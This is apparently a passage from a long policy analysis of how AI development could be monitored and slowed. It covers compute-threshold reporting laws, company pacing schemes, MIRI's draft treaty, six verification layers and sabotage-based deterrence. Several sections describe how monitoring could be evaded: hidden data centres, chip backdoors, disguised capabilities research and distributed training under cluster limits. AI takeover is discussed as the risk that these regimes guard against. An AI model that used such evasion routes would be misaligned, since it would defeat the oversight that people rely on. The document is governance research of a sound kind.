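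According to the reply, the plan already includes serious attempts to slow algorithmic progress. The reply accepts that once somebody discovers a fundamentally new approach, any covert project will learn of it and nobody can reverse that. One author estimates that covert projects could use about 38% of the declared projects' progress if all research were published, 24% if only selected auditors could see it, and 7% under strict secrecy. The reply accepts the 38% figure because openness helps regulators and rival countries judge whether the declared projects are safe.

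According to a commenter, Dean later agreed in a podcast that publication would not slow research enough by itself and that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Another commenter doubted that government agencies could slow research by more than half. At half the recent speed, a hundredfold gain would take about five years. Enforcing such limits would require monitoring the research, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to do this, with a separate group for covert projects.

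Another defence is that most algorithmic progress helps only developers with a lot of compute. One commenter put the share at about 90%, close to what Gundlach and colleagues found experimentally. This would protect an agreement against a university laboratory with a few dozen chips, but much less against a covert project with 500,000 H100e, which could test new methods at the scale of today's largest training runs.

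Alexander expects the agreement to last only a limited time for the same reason. If ordinary academic hardware could train a dangerous AI, a few scattered supercomputers would be enough for a covert project, and he thinks neither side could then verify the other's compliance. One commenter suggested that the plan should continuously measure the compute needed for frontier AI and treat it as the main warning sign, instead of assuming that it will stay high.

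## Laws, treaties and deterrence that depend on detection

Plan A works only if hidden projects stay too small or too slow to overtake the parties to the agreement before someone finds them. Reporting laws demand much less of monitors, because the developers they cover are well known and supply the figures themselves. Deterrence by sabotage demands more, because the suspected state doesn't help and its rivals may have little time to react. Agreements among leading companies to slow down and treaties that cap training fall between these extremes.

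### Reporting laws with a fixed threshold

Compute was a convenient legal trigger while developers improved their models mainly by using more of it in pretraining. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that regulators could track companies' compute and energy to see which were scaling up, and could roughly predict what the next model would be able to do. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation, which can use a lot of compute that the rules often don't count.

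Under the EU AI Act, a developer whose model passes 10^25 training operations has two weeks to notify the European Commission. This requirement took effect in August 2025. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it is not one.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets the threshold ten times higher. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review. The most demanding duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check it. New York and Illinois have since passed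 similar laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Regulators under these laws rarely have to search for developers. They need to know which companies are large, which is easy, and whether the reported figures are true, which satellite images can't show. Outside detection would matter only for a developer that didn't report, and a 90-day training run at the EU threshold draws about 4 MW, a small load for a data center.

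Anthropic's disclosure also shows that capable models can fall below a compute threshold. According to backslashN, the company clarified that its figures include reinforcement learning, so most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations even with that training counted. Anthropic probably still falls under SB 53, because one model above the threshold is enough to make its developer a "frontier developer". In the same discussion, Nesov guessed that both Fable 5 and Anthropic's next large model are above it, the latter at about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. But some SB 53 duties apply model by model, such as publishing a report when a new frontier model comes out, and they don't cover a model below the threshold even if it sets a performance record. The law doesn't apply at all to a developer that never crosses the threshold, and DeepSeek-V3 was below both the Californian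 and the European limits.

Other critics think compute thresholds catch too many developers. In October 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives him some support. It forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Safety advocates criticized the same bill for making a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

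Both complaints can be right. As spending rises, a fixed threshold covers more models that are nowhere near the frontier, while better methods let capable models stay below it. Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. It would catch a fairly steady 14–16 models a year. That suits a regulator who wants to watch the leaders, but it doesn't track a fixed level of danger, since models with last year's most dangerous capability are no longer covered as the largest run grows. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies now keep secret.

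*Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* requires recommendations on the definitions in California's law by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the purpose is to keep the law applied to developers at the frontier. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would bring most recent leading models back under the law, and the $500 million revenue test would still spare small companies the heaviest duties. But if algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take under 10^25 in about 16 months, so the state would have to lower the threshold at nearly every annual review.

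### Pacing agreements among the leading companies

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean influencing when AI systems above a given capability level appear in a country or in the world. Monitors therefore have to judge how capable AI systems are and how fast that capability is growing, and they can't see either in a photograph of a data centre.

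Anthropic's chief executive joined the call in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on risks can keep up. In November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed with an outline for legislation built on five principles:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators embedded in each company, with access like that of employees
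- a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- pacing of the frontier as a whole

Anthropic has begun to apply some of these proposals to itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, reports that the company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to work on its successor, while Amodei proposes that the law require 60–90 days. It also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

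None of these steps is visible from outside. During a pause in pretraining, the chips can serve customers or run experiments, so the site draws much the same power. Even the best power probe could show at most that a chip is training something. The waiting period concerns which model a company's own AI agents use, and only the company's logs record that.

Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen, two of the co-authors of Plan A, designed a reporting scheme to supply this kind of evidence. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe four steps:

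1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used, the person or account responsible, and the code, data or model involved.
2. It converts different chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs, using AI and human reviewers, into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. It also estimates how much compute was idle.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
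4. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

The companies would then move compute away from capabilities research. In the scheme's hypothetical example, the share of compute used for capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. In a companion post, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable regime in place.

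In the model Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, cutting the research share from 66% to 15% while keeping labour the same slows progress to about 51% of its former speed. Because halving the speed takes such a deep cut, a company has a strong incentive to cheat.

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version of their scheme would not withstand that pressure. They think further auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company under a 15% cap might be using 21%. It would then progress at about 60% of its former speed instead of 51%, so most of the slowdown would remain.

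Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, worry most about two loopholes, which are compute that a company uses outside its own logs and capabilities work filed under another heading. Either can happen without anyone deliberately lying. They accept that no definition can perfectly separate capabilities work from other work, and they would rather count harmless projects as capabilities research than miss ones that advance capabilities. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but then the company would have no reason to move compute to safety.

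OpenAI's Pachocki proposed a measure that needs less bookkeeping. Companies would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and each would promise not to pass a limit until it had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, as shown by the three Claude Sonnet models with equal loss and rising capability scores. Only the company has its loss figures, so a regulator would need to audit those too.

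Access provides much better evidence than an outsider could collect, but only about companies that grant it. A developer who stays out of the scheme is as hard to find as before. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and less to steal. That seems right for developers who mostly follow the leaders, though it would not stop one that can find its own methods. Amodei would slow the followers separately. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei supports three bills on chips, including the Chip Security Act. So a regime based on disclosure at home still relies on someone tracking chips abroad.

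### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It sorts training runs by size. The chip counts below assume 90 days of training at 40% utilisation.

| Operations in the run | Rule | H100s needed | Example |
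|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited | More than 320 | DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring | About 3 to 320 | Covenant-72B, 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Below 10^22 | No restriction | Fewer than 4 | The first Transformer (2017), 2.3 × 10^19 |

The treaty sets its compute limits low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take, and setting them too high could be disastrous. The smallest banned run needs about 320 H100s, which would cost $8 million and draw 0.4 MW, as much as 350 American homes. No satellite would pick out a site that small, so the treaty gains almost nothing from larger sites being easier to see.

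Instead, it prohibits anyone from keeping more than 16 H100e outside a monitored facility. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would use sales records, mandatory reports, power data, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites to find existing chips, and would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips to check whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections.

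A cluster within the size limit could still exceed the lower limit on training. Sixteen H100s could pass 10^22 operations in about 18 days, unmonitored and without the required approval. They would need nearly five years to reach 10^24, so the cluster limit is a better safeguard at that threshold. Distributed training weakens this safeguard because one run could use many small clusters, though each participant in Covenant-72B had at least eight B200s, equivalent to roughly 20 H100s, and would have been slightly over the cluster limit.

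A treaty meant to last for decades must also account for better algorithms. The drafters expect models trained at the 10^24 limit to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time any agreement begins. The next table shows how long it would take, at several rates of algorithmic progress, for a capability that needs 10^26 operations today to fit under each of three limits.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Under the EU's 10^25 | Under MIRI's ban, 10^24 | Under MIRI's approval rule, 10^22 |
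|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 11 years | 23 years |
| 1.2-fold | 13 years | 25 years | 51 years |

Better chips do not change these times, because the limits count operations. The sixfold rate is probably too fast for a world under the treaty, since leading companies achieved it with enormous research compute, and some gains shrink in small models. Even so, a cap on compute alone would not last for decades. For a hundredfold margin to last 20 years, progress would have to stay below about 26% a year. If the dangerous capability needed 10^28 operations, the margin would be ten thousandfold, and progress could reach about 58% a year over the same period.

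The drafters therefore also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. I think the treaty's survival would depend on this restriction, which is also the hardest to enforce. According to Barnett, one of the drafters, eight H100s were enough for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, so a cap of 16 would stop few of those. Monitors would have to learn about the research through interviews and whistleblowers, which are least effective in a closed country.

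The treaty also lets governments lower the limits, which would restore the margin. But the 10^22 limit already corresponds to a handful of H100s, and further cuts would eventually extend enforcement to ordinary computers. The drafters believe their scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They warn that delay makes faster feedback loops, wider distribution of hardware and new chip suppliers more likely, any of which could make robust monitoring impossible. They also accept that the political will does not exist yet.

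### Six layers of verification

MIRI's draft needs methods that work against a state determined to cheat, and any one method might fail. Baker and colleagues propose six, which they call layers:

- **Security features on the chip** would log what the chip does. They offer the clearest view, but the chip's supplier might build in a backdoor, and insecure chips might need replacing.
- **Network taps** would copy the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the work the operator declared. Engineers could add some versions to existing chips.
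- **Analog sensors**, such as power meters, would measure the total compute used. Inspectors would rerun samples of the declared work on trusted chips and check that it accounts for the total.
- **Whistleblower programmes** depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.
- **Interviews** depend on whether those people can all lie convincingly.
- **National intelligence** needs no permission from the suspected state, but other countries may have trouble checking its findings.

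Each full layer is meant to verify compliance by itself, including the absence of hidden data centres. The layers are also meant to rely on different mechanisms, so that defeating one does not defeat the others. For example, a backdoor in a chip would not change the reading on a power meter, and a loyal workforce would not stop a network tap from working.

The value of this kind of redundancy depends on the layers failing independently. If each of six independent layers has a 30% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.7^6, or 88%. If the three layers built on equipment always fail together, and so do the three built on people, there are only two independent chances and the probability drops to 51%. A state might come close to this by hiding a whole data centre, with no taps or sensors at the site and a small vetted staff who never meet an inspector.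 The equipment layers would then depend on some separate way of finding the chips.

Baker and colleagues consider the personnel layers ready to use, though their effectiveness is uncertain. They expect determined states to be able to get around the equipment layers until researchers make substantial progress. With only the three personnel layers, the same 30% chance per layer gives a 66% chance of detection. A state could lower that chance further by refusing to cooperate, but its rivals could treat the refusal as a sign of guilt, as governments do in nuclear inspections.

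The six-layer analysis covers rules for projects that use thousands of chips for months. A run at the EU threshold falls within that scope, but one at MIRI's 10^24 limit needs only about 320 H100s. The six layers therefore suit an agreement among states about their largest projects better than they suit MIRI's draft, unless the methods also work on much smaller clusters.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

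A state that cannot verify an agreement might threaten to stop its rival's project by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed.

The argument is that whoever first builds superintelligence might dominate everyone else or lose control of it. Either outcome threatens rival states, so they have reason to sabotage a project that comes close. They could start by covertly degrading a training run and go as far as firing missiles at a data centre. If every state expects this response, none should try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that this deterrence already exists.

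Deterrence works only if rivals notice a project in time and correctly judge how close it is to something dangerous. Noticing the site is easier than judging its progress. The leading sites are the world's most visible AI projects and keep growing, so scale helps deterrence more than it helps MIRI's treaty.

A project's scale is almost no help in judging how capable its AI is. Stargate Abilene would look the same from above whether it was training a model or answering customers. More efficient methods could also greatly increase capability at a site that rivals have watched for years, without new chips or extra power, so a state that waits for a visible change might wait too long.

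False alarms could start a war. Suppose one of the 99 AI data centres on Epoch AI's list held a dangerous project, and an intelligence agency had a test that was right 95% of the time for every site. The test would probably flag the dangerous site, but also about five harmless ones, so any flagged site would have only about a one-in-six chance of being the dangerous one. Better evidence from hackers or informants would improve those odds, but few governments would want to bomb another nuclear power even if the chance were 50%.

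Published criticism concentrates on these points. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would find it harder to watch one another's progress than the scheme assumes. David Abecassis, who helped draft MIRI's agreement, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the scheme needs changes to meet the conditions for deterrence. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

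In the original proposal, Hendrycks and colleagues list surveillance of rival projects and the setting of thresholds for escalation among the difficulties that have no neat technical solution. They recommend clearly communicated steps of escalation, data centres far from cities, and transparency into what the data centres are doing. Transparency matters most, and it would require each state to let its rival look inside. The more stable form of deterrence therefore needs some of the same access as a treaty. Without that access, deterrence depends on spies, whose record against the nuclear programmes of the 1940s was mixed.

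An attack can also leave the attacker knowing less about the program it targeted, as the bombing of Iran's enrichment plants did. A trained model is much easier to move than uranium. A strike could destroy the chips, but a copy of the model might survive on a few disks, and enough chips to run it might be in another building.

### What each regime has to see

The four kinds of regime also differ in how quickly they need information. A regulator can correct a late report, and an auditor who finds a false disclosure can demand a new one two weeks later. Treaty inspectors have to find a banned run before it finishes, and a state relying on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds.

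| Regime | What someone must see | Who must see it | How soon | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting laws (EU AI Act, SB 53) | The operations used to train each large model | A regulator, from the developer's own report | Within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold, or by release in California | Dangerous models that need fewer operations than the threshold |
| Pacing agreements | How a company divides its compute, and which models do its research | Auditors and embedded evaluators | Every few weeks | Disguised capabilities research, or a fast developer outside the agreement |
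| MIRI's draft treaty | Every cluster above 16 H100e, and banned research | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Before a banned run finishes, typically within months | Chips that nobody located, and algorithms that need very few of them |
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | How close a rival is to a decisive capability | Intelligence agencies, without the rival's consent | Before the rival succeeds, possibly within days or weeks | Rapid progress inside buildings that look unchanged |
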